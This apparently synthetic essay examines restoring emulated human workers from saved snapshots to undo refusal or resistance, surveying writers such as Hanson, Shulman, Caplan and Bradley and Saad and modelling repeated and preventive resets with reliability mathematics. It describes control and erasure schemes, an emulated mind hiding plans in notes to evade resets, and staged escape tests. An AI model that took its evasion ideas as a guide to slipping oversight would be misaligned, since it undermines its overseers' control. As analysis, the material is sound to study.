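# Restoring an emulated worker from a snapshot taken before it resisted

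## What restoring an emulated worker would involve

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which would then think and act much as that person did. An emulated worker is an emulation put to work. Because it would be a program as well as a mind, whoever controls the hardware and files (the owner, whatever the law calls them) could return it to an earlier saved state. If the worker refused an order, protested, did poor work on purpose or organised with others against the owner, the owner could respond by restoring it, also called rolling it back. The owner would stop the worker and continue from a snapshot, a complete record of its state made before the resistance began.

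Nobody has emulated a human brain, so restoring an emulated worker is still hypothetical. How it would work is fairly clear, though, because it follows from what an emulation is.

### Why a mind could be saved like a file

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces only outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. An emulated worker in this sense has the person's own memories, habits and temper, which would make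 the worker useful but might also lead the worker to refuse.

The formal version in Sandberg and Bostrom is short. A system has a state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under the influence of inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

For a brain, x is everything that varies, including which neurons are active, which connections exist, and how strong each connection is. The rule f describes how those things change, including how experience strengthens or weakens a connection. Learning therefore changes x but not f. A snapshot is a copy of x at one moment, and restoration replaces the current x with that copy.

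Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that update them, but not an account of how the parts produce intelligence. An owner could also save, copy and reload an emulated worker's mind without anyone understanding how it works.

Software for modelling nerve cells already works this way on a small scale. NEURON, a program for simulating neurons, has a function that saves a simulation's state so that the simulation can run on and later be returned to that state. A later version, documented on Debian's *BBSaveState* page, handles files of many gigabytes spread over thousands of processors. Its developers first wrote it for the Blue Brain project's model of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But a restored simulation can behave differently from the original. When a user of NEST, another simulator, reported this,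 Hans Ekkehard Plesser of the Norwegian University of Life Sciences replied that it was expected, because signals in transit between neurons were lost, the random-number generators started from a different point, and some internal workings of the neuron models did not carry over.

Researchers don't yet know which details of a living brain matter for memory. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Of 21 who chose one of the standard answers, 17 agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths. The respondents have a stake in the answer, and a 2026 result complicates their view. Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* cites a paper in *Science* in which mice kept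 their memories even though a hibernation-like state had removed roughly half of the synapses in the hippocampus. This uncertainty is a problem for whoever builds the first emulation, but once a model works, its snapshot only has to include every variable that the model uses, and a programmer can list those.

Brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly, and only in part. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published the wiring of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. In March of that year the San Francisco company Eon Systems had shown a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. The simulated fly cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), so a restoration would have no learning to undo.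 Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Lifelike movement does not prove that a copy is faithful either, since Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes a simulated fly body that walks very realistically when driven by a worm's wiring through a trained artificial network. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) forecasts that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The human brain has about 86 billion, and mapping all its synapses is far beyond present means, according to the review summarised in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades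 away".

### From saving to resuming

Suppose an owner saves a snapshot of a worker on day 0 of a new project, when the worker knows the trade and is willing to begin. About three months later, the worker refuses to go on, and the owner restores the worker to day 0.

To make the snapshot, the owner's software pauses the program between two updates, copies every variable and lets the program continue. The worker would not notice the pause, because the program runs no steps during it. The file then stays the same while the worker changes. Hanson (2016) makes the same point about copies in *The Age of Em*, an economist's book-length forecast of a society of emulations ("ems"). He writes that a new copy starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, and that their experiences then diverge.

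Once the worker begins to resist, the owner has to notice. An open refusal is hard to miss, but deliberately slow work may look like a difficult project for weeks. In either case, the resistance probably started before the day it showed, which matters when the owner picks a snapshot.

Next the owner halts the worker. The owner can save the halted state too, and start it again later to find out what went wrong. Hanson expects archived copies to have a similar use in law, clarifying what someone knew and intended.

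The later the snapshot, the more it keeps of what the worker has learned about the project, but the more likely it is to contain a half-formed version of the grievance. In the example, the owner goes back to day 0 and loses three months of learning.

The owner can choose a restore point more precisely if snapshots are affordable enough to save often. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save archive copies at least every five subjective minutes, meaning five minutes as the em experiences them. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, that is every 0.3 seconds of outside time. A worker running round the clock at human speed and saved every five minutes would leave 25,920 snapshots after ninety days.

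Storing all 25,920 copies may be very cheap compared with running the worker. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's related reasoning that an emulation needs more computing power the faster it runs, but about the same amount of memory at any speed. At some very low speed, computing power and memory therefore cost the same. Hanson's middle estimate of that speed was one ten-billionth of human speed. On that estimate, storing one idle copy for a year would cost about as much as running a worker at human speed for three milliseconds, and storing all 25,920 would cost less than a minute and a half of running. At the unfavourable end of Hanson's range, one millionth of human speed, storing them all for a year would cost nine or ten days of running, which is noticeable but bearable.

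These figures depend on hardware prices from 2015 and on guesses about how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons would need 8,000 terabytes of storage and 10^18 operations a second, and that a fuller electrical model would need 10,000 terabytes and 10^22 operations a second. The fuller model needs only a quarter more storage but ten thousand times as much computation, so if the simpler model were good enough, saving an emulation would be far more expensive relative to running it. The case for restoration does not depend on the exact interval between snapshots, because the example needs only one. Even if Hanson were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the owner would still have a snapshot for every three and a half days.

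Last, the owner loads the day-0 file and starts it. The worker experiences no gap between the save and the restart, so the owner has to decide what to tell the worker about the time that has passed.

### What comes back and what does not

Restoration undoes every change in the worker since the snapshot. The worker loses the three months of memories, along with any skills, friendships, dislikes, plans and promises made in that time, and its tiredness and mood from the last week. Ordinary forgetting removes less, because people can keep a skill, feeling or habit without consciously remembering how they acquired it. Psychologists call this implicit memory, and they call acquiring such things without awareness implicit learning. A full restoration removes what the worker gained this way too, because it resets every connection, not only those that carry recollections.

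The restored worker keeps everything it had on day 0, including its character, values, training and old loyalties, along with any resentment it had not yet acted on.

Restoring the worker does not reverse what happened elsewhere during the three months. The owner still has the work delivered before the refusal. Logs and messages still exist, and the date is three months later than the worker remembers. Colleagues remember the worker, perhaps remember the refusal, and may behave differently towards someone who has no idea why. Other copies of the same person, if any are running, are unaffected and may have heard what happened. The owner's main gain from the episode is knowing what the restored worker does not, which is when the refusal came, what it was over, and what warning signs preceded it. The owner can use this to change the task, the hours or the company the worker keeps before the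 second attempt.

Loading the snapshot also leaves it intact, so the owner can return to the same day 0 repeatedly. Some writers have proposed restoring on a schedule, before the worker shows any resistance (preventive restoration). An owner could also start many short-lived copies from one good state to save on running costs.

### Restoring, erasing and rewiring

Two other interventions are easy to confuse with restoration. An owner might delete selected memories, such as those of a particular quarrel, and leave the rest of the three months intact. An owner might also alter the mind's wiring to make the worker more patient or obedient.

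Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, combine all three in one invented case. A company called OpenMind builds Emma, an emulation based on thousands of brain scans, and tests her in staged situations. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, tweaks her parameters and tests her again. Separately, it rolls her back to earlier states because she works better in them than when she is tired or past her prime. Bradley and Saad are philosophers who wrote the story to raise moral objections, not to forecast. Still, it is relevant here that OpenMind uses rollback to make Emma productive again, but also adjusts her parameters when it wants to change what she chooses.

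The three also require very different knowledge. To delete the memory of one quarrel from a mind, someone has to find it among the connections, along with whatever the worker has since concluded from it. To make a mind more obedient and leave its competence intact, someone has to know how both arise. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, and that nobody will be able to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. Restoration requires no such knowledge, so it is the only one of the three that an owner could perform as soon as emulations existed. However, it can only return a worker to a state that the worker has already been in, so it cannot produce a more docile worker than the archive contains.

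### The same mind a second time

In the notation above, the second run starts from the same x(0) and follows the same f, so only the inputs and chance can make it come out differently. NEURON's developers say they intend saving, running on and restoring a simulation with no randomness to give the same result every time. A restored worker who met exactly the same inputs, with the same random numbers, would refuse at the same moment and in the same words.

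No real workplace would repeat itself so exactly. By the time the worker is restored, the project is three months further on and the owner has presumably changed something. Even under identical orders, two runs could diverge, since Sandberg and Bostrom allow that noise or chaos may make emulations behave differently from each other, within the range expected of the original person. A second run might never reach the refusal if an unlucky remark in week ten caused it, but a different week ten would hardly help if the cause was what the project requires this kind of person to do.

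Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions. Shulman counts this as an advantage, because an owner who has tested one copy for loyalty knows something about all of them. But the copies also share any disposition to refuse under certain conditions, which can be present in the snapshot without showing until those conditions occur. The owner has good evidence that the worker on day 0 is willing to start, but also has evidence, from the only trial so far, that three months of this project led the same mind to refuse.

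## What writers on emulated labour have argued about resets

Even if an owner has tested a snapshot for loyalty, copies started from it will have experiences that may change what they value. Shulman proposes a preventive form of restoration that leaves little time for this. Each copy works for a short period, and then a fresh copy of the same snapshot replaces it. Shulman suggests that a state could staff its army, police and bureaucracy in this way and prevent "ideological drift".

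The workers in this scheme consent to being deleted before their values can diverge. They belong to what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for aims they share. Shulman thinks emulations who cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape, which is relevant to an owner hoping to restore a worker who has just refused. Shulman's owner gets loyalty by choosing the right person and testing copies in staged situations, and uses resets only to stop the loyalty from wearing off.

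### Short lives for willing workers

Most of the reasons these writers give for resets concern cost. People work worse when tired, distracted or bored, so in Shulman's scenario an owner would save a worker when it was working best, start a copy from that snapshot for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, the worker would first learn the particulars, and the owner would then take a new snapshot and run copies from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If competition had already pushed wages down to the price of running an emulation, workers who accepted deletion could outbid the others for hardware and would soon make up most of the population.

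Hanson gave a simpler argument, based on hardware costs, for expecting most em workers to be short-lived copies. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he compared an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy who works for eight hours and then ends. The first needs twenty-four hours of hardware time for a day's work and the second needs eight, so each hour of the copy's work costs a third as much. He added that a copy could retire to a slow, cheap life of leisure instead of ending.

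Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 study of whole brain emulation, discusses similar questions in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, Bostrom observes that cheap copying will often make it convenient to copy an emulation and turn the copy off later, and gives further reasons why very short lives might suit some work. Bostrom also raises the possibility that artificial minds will live much like slaves, and that their makers will select minds that like living that way.

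Hanson doubts that Shulman's owner would gain much from making loyalty so uniform. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that copies adapt to their different jobs, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If all the copies are short-lived and start from a single version, that version may be much worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from devotion. Before being copied, an em would agree that the copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay its way. Such contracts would still favour people who accept the terms peacefully, but would not require them to share one set of aims.

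Shulman's own reasoning implies a weakness in agreeing in advance. Every copy starts out remembering that it agreed, but it is hours or weeks older when it has to honour the agreement, and its willingness to end can drift in that time like any other value. Consent from the person who was scanned may be worth even less. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that some people would already allow copying with almost no assurances about the copy's fate, such as egoists who do not identify with their copies. But an egoist's copy is also an egoist, and will care a great deal about its own fate.

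### Notes from one reset to the next

In a thought experiment from an online forum, an emulated scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability runs at very high speed and has the task of taking over the world and improving it. After every subjective hour, the scientist is reset to the original snapshot to keep power from corrupting a good person. Each version may leave information for the next, but only in a limited form such as a virtual book or library.

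Supporters of the plan argued that thoughtful, stable people in calm surroundings seldom change their values within an hour. They admitted that drift was still possible, but thought it less likely in an hour than in a thousand years. Others replied that even someone like Gandhi might come to dislike the resets and pass on a plan to prevent them. One participant argued that limiting the format of the notes would not solve this, because anything the scientist achieved would change the world, and later versions would learn from the changed world as well as from the book. The notes would also take longer to read as they piled up. That would be a reason to lengthen the interval between resets, perhaps to a week, but doing so would give each version more time to turn against the arrangement.

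The objection is sound, though neither side could estimate the risk. A full restoration removes a grievance from the worker's mind but not from anything the worker wrote down. The owner could read the notes before passing them on and would catch an open call to resist, but a plan that somebody of Einstein's ability hid in technical notes would be much harder to spot.

Some jobs avoid the difficulty because each version has to pass almost nothing on to the next. Shulman imagines rival states that agree to let joint teams of emulations inspect their territory for treaty violations. If the inspectors were regularly restored to saved states, no country would need to fear that another would use what the inspectors had seen against it. Shulman would also make the inspectors' messages public and keep them short to prevent codes. This arrangement depends on the inspectors forgetting, whereas an engineer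 three months into a project is useful largely because of what they have learned in that time.

Several participants in the forum discussion appealed to consent. They proposed starting with someone who was willing to be reset and could be expected to stay willing for the hour. One participant who offered to volunteer wanted to do shorter trial runs first and to be in a good mood when the snapshot was taken.

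### Whether coercion would pay

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, expects that owners won't need emulated workers' consent. In his 2016 review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, which began a long exchange between the two, he asks why owners would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find and motivate them with threats of pain.

In the fullest version of the argument, Caplan says that most people and their legal systems will not regard emulations as human. The humans who make the first copies will choose whose brain to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, so they can pick docile people and enslave them. An owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to see how much they can achieve, and then hold every other copy to that standard on pain of torture. Caplan sees little danger of organised rebellion, because owners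 will have bred emulations for docility, as farmers have bred livestock.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends nothing on frightening them. Historical owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, and Caplan says emulation would achieve the same result faster. On his account, owners would remove most resistance before the work starts by selecting for docility, and use fear to control the rest.

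Caplan does not mention restoration, which would make it harder to control workers through fear. A punishment deters a worker who remembers it or expects it, and restoration deletes the memory. The owner would have to tell the restored worker what happened to its predecessor, and hope the worker believed it. Restoration would also undo breaking, which works by changing a person permanently. An owner who had broken a worker would want to take a new snapshot afterwards, because restoring an older one would bring back the unbroken worker.

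In his main reply, *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson argues that how well punishments and bonuses work depends on what the boss can observe. A galley boss who can watch each rower can whip whoever slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrived, which also depends on luck, neither whips nor bonuses will achieve much. Hanson argues that complex modern jobs are closer to the last case. Workers know things about their situation that the boss does not, so he has to give them good reasons to act on that knowledge. Resentful workers can do hidden damage, and frightened ones think less clearly. Caplan's trial copies would show what a person can generally do, but not what a specific worker could have done on a given day.

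The evidence on each side is thin. Caplan argued in an earlier post on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that terror works even for complex tasks when workers can't. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. This shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but one case cannot show that they did it better than they would have unafraid. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had found no research in which robot-like or tortured workers were the most productive in modern jobs. In *The Future of Slavery* he adds that psychologists group docility with traits that go with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. Caplan could fairly answer that none of the workers in that research were slaves. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, also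 criticised Hanson's history, calling his review of the literature too quick and some of its statements simply wrong.

Neither economist discusses how frequent snapshots would affect this dispute. An owner could start ten copies from Tuesday morning's snapshot, give them the same job under different incentives and compare the results to find out what was possible that day. This would extend Caplan's method from general ability to particular circumstances, though at ten times the running cost. It would fail if all ten held back equally, which is a real possibility for copies with the same grievance.

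Resets might also answer Hanson's point about resentment. Suppose the owner restores a worker every night from the same snapshot, taken when it was content. The worker has no lingering anger and remembers no threats, so the owner gets the goodwill that Hanson says complex work needs without having to earn it again each day. I think this is the best case for resets that the exchange supports, but it covers only work that somebody can do without remembering the previous day. Hanson's objection is about jobs in which knowledge of local conditions matters most. In those jobs the owner has to let the worker keep its memories from day to day, and it may grow resentful as a result.

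Resistance would be hardest to notice in workers who run much faster than their owner. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a human who checked on fast emulations once a day would see each worker only once every three or four years of the worker's time. A grievance could begin, spread and turn into sabotage between inspections. The owner could appoint emulated supervisors who run at the same speed, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers they supervise, as human managers do with their staff.

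The saved scan might also be of someone unsuited to forced labour. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status* he argues that such people must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. If an owner later enslaved a copy and it rebelled, restoring the original scan would bring back somebody who still expected decent treatment.

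Hanson separately argues that owning workers would hardly be worth the trouble. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom: nobody gains by enslaving a man unless his free wage would be well above the cost of his upkeep. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and free ones earn $100, an owner who pays no wage gains $90. If competition pushes the wage down to about $10, the gain disappears. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* added that if workers earn 0.1 percent more than their upkeep, monitoring that costs 0.1 percent of upkeep consumes the whole surplus. The cost of relearning after a restoration would also consume it.

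This argument depends on wages falling that far. Hanson warns that a legal minimum wage would tempt people to run hidden, enslaved copies. Low wages also make it harder to give up the two-thirds saving on hardware from short-lived copies. Hanson's economics therefore suggest that there would be a great many resets, mostly of workers who had accepted them beforehand, and that few owners would restore slaves who had rebelled.

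### What each step does to Emma

The owner in Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind, faces an unwilling mind, or at least one whose consent it never seeks. Its staged tests set Emma's values against humanity's interests. The company often tricks her into believing she has escaped, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, OpenMind carries out the erasure, the adjustment and the retest, each for a different purpose.

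Erasing Emma's memory makes the next test more reliable. If she remembered that her last escape was staged, she might suspect the next one and behave well until she was sure it was real. The erasure doesn't change the values that produced her choice, so without the adjustment she would probably choose the same way again in a similar situation. In the story, an automated process makes this adjustment by altering her neural parameters to remove whatever pattern the overseers dislike, partly by inducing stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. The company then tests her again to see whether the change worked.

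If OpenMind erased Emma's memory by loading an old snapshot, it would have to make the adjustment after loading and then save the result. Otherwise the next restoration would undo the adjustment along with the memory.

Even with all three steps, Emma goes through about 10 million subjective years of refinement and testing, in just under two years of outside time, before the company allows her a limited release. At first, exclusion, betrayal and bereavement can still turn her against the company's aims, and further adjustments only "mostly" fix this. The figures are invented, so they are not evidence of how hard the task would be, but Bradley and Saad did imagine a company with total power over Emma and few scruples.

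Of the writers discussed here, only Bradley and Saad describe an owner who wipes an unwilling emulation's memory when it makes choices the owner doesn't want. None of the writers claims that restoration alone would end resistance. Bradley and Saad come closest when they describe OpenMind also erasing Emma's memory regularly, even when she behaves as intended, so that she has no opportunity to form subversive plans. They cite Bostrom's book and a 2012 paper by Armstrong and colleagues for this practice.

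Routine erasure of this kind could work without any adjustment, as long as a plan takes longer to form than the interval between erasures and Emma leaves herself no notes. It would hinder resistance that needs time, such as a conspiracy, a slow-growing grudge or an organised strike. It would do little to stop a worker who finds an order intolerable on first hearing, because that worker needs no memory of earlier orders to refuse.

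## Models of when a restored worker resists again

Some simple mathematics shows how much better restoration should work against resistance that needs months to grow than against a refusal on first hearing. It starts from the equation that Sandberg and Bostrom use for an emulation, with the brain's noise N added to the state x and the inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t), N(t))

If two runs share x(0), the inputs and the noise, they also share x(1), x(2) and every later state, including the one in which the worker refuses. Runs from the same x(0) can therefore end differently only if the inputs or the noise differ.

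### How far noise could change the outcome

The owner would have some control over the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain's randomness could be replaced by a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose numbers look random but follow entirely from a starting value called the seed. The owner could replay the noise exactly by saving the generator's state along with the worker, or get new noise by changing the seed. NEURON's developers already aim for exact replay, and the NEST simulator must give the same results for the same network on any number of machines, according to *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation tools.

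*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment similar to restoring a worker twice, but with a tiny piece of simulated rat cortex. The model had 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The researchers let it run, saved its full state, and resumed it twice from that state with different random seeds. Within 20 milliseconds, neuron voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When the researchers kept the random numbers the same and added a single extra spike in one neuron, the runs still diverged, but more slowly.

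Noise therefore changes the details of brain activity almost at once, but it may have much less effect on what the brain does. When Nolte and colleagues fed the model signals recorded from a live animal as its whiskers moved, the overall pattern of firing looked almost identical in both runs, and a few neurons fired at nearly the same moments every time. Two runs can therefore differ in nearly every detail and still respond to the same event in much the same way. The result can't be used to estimate how likely a refusal is to repeat, because a patch of cortex responding to a whisker is very different from a person deciding whether to obey an order.

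### Four causes of a refusal

How much restoration achieves depends on why the worker refused. The worker may have a standing disposition to refuse a certain kind of order as soon as it is given. An emulated accountant who has never been willing to sign false accounts will refuse on the day someone asks, whether that is day 2 or day 90. Restoration removes the memory of the request but not the unwillingness, so if the owner gives the order again, the accountant will probably refuse again, and about as quickly.

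A grievance can also build up, for instance from long hours or broken promises. Restoration returns it to its level in the snapshot, and the same conditions then rebuild it in about the same time. Some discoveries also take time. The accountant might need two months of reading invoices to work out that the company is laundering money. Restoration erases that conclusion, but the invoices are still in the files, and the same mind is likely to reach the same conclusion from them. Restoration therefore delays resistance by about two months, or longer if the owner hides the invoices.

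Sometimes the cause is chance. A worker who was close to undecided might refuse because of noise or something trivial that happened that morning, and might not refuse when run again. Computer engineers have long relied on retrying for the same reason. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, reported that faults in production software are often transient, so a system can often carry on by undoing the failed step and trying again. The accountant's scruple is more like the other kind of fault, which returns whenever the program receives the same input and can't be fixed by retrying.

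Finally, somebody may have persuaded the worker to resist. Restoring the worker undoes the persuasion but does not affect the persuader. A colleague who remembers which arguments worked may need less time on the second attempt. The owner could separate the two, or also restore the colleague if the colleague is an emulation, though this gets harder once resistance has spread through a group.

Software engineers treat comparable failures differently depending on their cause. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) recommends changing a program's environment when a failure depends on that environment, and restarting the program early when errors accumulate as it runs. An owner could likewise change who the worker talks to, so that no one persuades it to resist, and restore it on a schedule to keep a grievance from building up. Neither would help if the worker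 is disposed to resist every version of the order.

### Giving the same order again and again

Suppose chance does play a part, and a worker restored to the same snapshot and given the same order complies with probability q. If the noise in each attempt is independent of the others, the worker refuses all n times with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of at least one compliance is therefore

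1 − (1 − q)^n

If q were 0.05, an illustrative value and not a measured rate, the owner would need 1/q = 20 attempts on average. The chance of success is about 64 percent within 20 attempts, 90 percent within 45, and 99 percent within 90.

The owner could make these attempts one after another or start 45 copies at once. Either way, the total running time depends on how soon each copy refuses. If the worker refuses within a minute of hearing the order, 20 attempts take about 20 minutes. If it refuses only after three months of work, the 19 failures alone take nearly five years.

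The worker that finally complies has the same disposition as the ones that refused, and it complied because the noise in its run was different. If the owner gives it another order of the same kind, the chance of compliance is again about 5 percent, unless complying has itself changed the worker. The owner may learn from one success that q is not zero.

An owner could still get a worker to carry out a series of orders by saving a new snapshot after each success. Ten such orders would then take about 200 attempts. If the owner always returned to the original snapshot, the worker would have to comply with all ten in a single run, which has a probability of 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Saving the noise that worked would not help, because replaying it with the same order would only reproduce the same work, and a new order would be a new input. In Nolte and colleagues' model, even one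 extra spike was enough to make the activity diverge.

The formula assumes that q is a fixed number, and philosophers have disputed this assumption in a very similar case. Peter van Inwagen imagined God returning the universe many times to the moment before a woman called Alice decides whether to lie. If her choice is not determined in advance, she will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Van Inwagen expects the share of lies to settle at some value, such as 30 percent, and concludes that her choice is a matter of chance and so not free. Buchak replies in *Free Acts and Chance* that this argument assumes what it should prove. Under the law of large numbers, the share will settle only if each replay has the same fixed probability of a lie. Alice could lie once, tell the truth the next nine times, lie the next 90 times, tell the truth the next 900 times, and so on, and the share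 of lies would never settle.

Buchak adds that nobody could test what Alice would do. This objection is much weaker for an emulated Alice, because her owner could run the test. The snapshot fixes her state, the owner can hold the inputs constant, and the noise comes from a generator with known statistics, so q is the proportion of possible noise sequences that end in compliance. This q applies only to one exact set of inputs, though, so in practice it may change if the date, the task or the manager's tone changes between attempts.

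The chance that a restored worker complies, q, may also be zero, in which case no number of attempts is enough, and the owner would be slow to find out. After 45 refusals in a row, the owner could be 95 percent confident only that q was below about 6.5 percent. If q were 1 percent, another hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one compliance, so even a hundred more refusals would not establish that q was zero.

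### Restoring the worker before it refuses

If resistance takes time to develop, the owner can try restoring the worker before it resists. Reliability engineers study a similar problem with machine parts. Under a policy called age replacement, an operator replaces a part when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. A refusal corresponds to a failure, and returning the worker to day 0 corresponds to fitting a new part. Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, notes that the policy makes sense if a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate rises with age.

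The failure rate here is the hazard, the chance per unit of working time that a worker who has not yet resisted begins to. Let S(t) be the probability that the worker has still not resisted at time t after the snapshot. If the owner restores it at time T or when it refuses, whichever comes first, each cycle ends in a refusal with probability 1 − S(T). The average length of a cycle is the area under S from 0 to T. Dividing one by the other gives the long-run rate of refusals, a formula that *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies to computer hardware in orbit:

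refusals per day = (1 − S(T)) / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

If a worker's grievance grows over time, so does its chance of refusing on any given day. Suppose slights arrive at random, one every 30 days on average, and the worker refuses at the third. Without restoration, it refuses after 90 days on average. If the owner restores it to its day 0 state every 20 days, it refuses only when three slights fall within the same 20-day period. This happens in about 3 percent of periods, or roughly once every 660 working days.

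Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, proved a general result of this kind for devices that suffer random shocks. If each shock is more likely to break the device than the one before, the hazard rises with time. *Multivariate Shock Models for Distributions with Increasing Hazard Rate Average* covers damage that adds up until it passes a threshold, and shows that under certain conditions the hazard, averaged over the time since the start, rises. But that model assumes damage never heals. An apology or a holiday might reduce a worker's grievance, and then the hazard need not keep rising.

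For the worker who refuses after about three months, suppose S(t) = exp(−(t/100)²), with t in days. The hazard is t/5,000 per day, which is 0.2 percent on day 10 and 1.8 percent on day 90. If the owner restores this worker only after it refuses, it refuses once every 89 days on average. If the owner also restores it after 20 days without a refusal, 3.9 percent of cycles end in refusal and the average cycle lasts 19.7 days, so it refuses about once every 500 working days.

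Restoring the worker helps only if its hazard rises with time. If the hazard is constant, a worker on day 50 is no more likely to refuse tomorrow than a worker on day 0, so returning it to day 0 does not help. If the hazard falls with time, each restoration puts the worker back into its riskiest period. The table compares three invented workers, each of whom would refuse after 89 days on average if never restored. The one with the falling hazard has S(t) = exp(−√(t/44.3)).

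| Hazard after the snapshot | Working days per refusal if restored only after refusing | If also restored every 40 days | If also restored every 20 days | If also restored every 10 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rises | 89 | 257 | 503 | 1,002 |
| Stays constant | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Falls | 89 | 36 | 26 | 19 |

*Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement* (2026) cites a 1975 theorem by two founders of the theory, Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan. It shows that age replacement never makes failures more frequent if units are "new better than used", meaning that a new unit is at least as likely to last any given length of time as one that has already been running. The hazard of such units does not have to rise at every moment.

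The rising case in the table is also favourable to the owner because its hazard starts at zero. Suppose the same worker also has a constant 1 in 500 chance per day of refusing for unrelated reasons. Restoring it every 20 days would then give about one refusal every 250 days. No schedule could do better than one every 500 days, because even very frequent restoration only keeps the worker at the hazard it had in the snapshot.

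Nobody knows how an emulated worker's hazard of resisting again would change with time. *The Analysis of Interfirm Worker Mobility* (Farber, 1994) used a large survey of young workers and found that the monthly chance of a job ending rises to a peak at three months and then declines. This is only a weak hint, because jobs end for many reasons other than resistance. Some of the decline may also come from sorting, where restless people leave early and steadier ones remain. Farber found that people who had often changed jobs before were more likely to do so again. Sorting would not lower the hazard of copies from one snapshot, because they are all the same person, but settling in might.

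If an emulated worker's hazard of resisting did peak at three months, an owner who returned it to day 0 every three months would never let it get past the difficult period. The owner would do better to let the worker settle, save a new snapshot and restore it from that one.

Going back only a short way can also be a mistake. To preserve the worker's experience, an owner might restore the worker to an hour before the refusal. Reliability engineers call this a minimal repair, which returns a failed item to its condition just before it failed. *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement* explains that whether this is better than a full renewal depends on how the item ages. With the rising hazard above, the owner could expect 25 refusals in the first 500 days, against about five from restoring the worker to day 0 each time. By day 500 the worker would be refusing about every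 ten days. The estimate of 25 assumes that the last hour could go differently. If the worker had already made up its mind when the snapshot was taken, it would refuse again within the hour.

Preventive restoration has its own cost. On the 20-day schedule, the owner makes about 24 planned restorations for every refusal. If a refusal costs c_f and a planned restoration costs c_p, the average cost per day is

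C(T) = [c_f(1 − S(T)) + c_p S(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

*Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) states that there is exactly one best interval between planned replacements when the hazard rises without limit and a failure costs more than a planned replacement. For the illustrative worker, if a refusal costs ten times as much as a planned restoration, the best interval is about 34 days, and restoring on that schedule cuts the total cost by nearly half compared with waiting for refusals. If a refusal costs only twice as much, the best interval is about 109 days, by which time most runs would already have ended in refusal, and the saving is about 3 percent.

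These calculations treat c_p as fixed. An operator who replaces an old machine part usually loses no knowledge, but a worker returned to day 0 loses more learning the longer it has worked.

### What the owner learns between attempts

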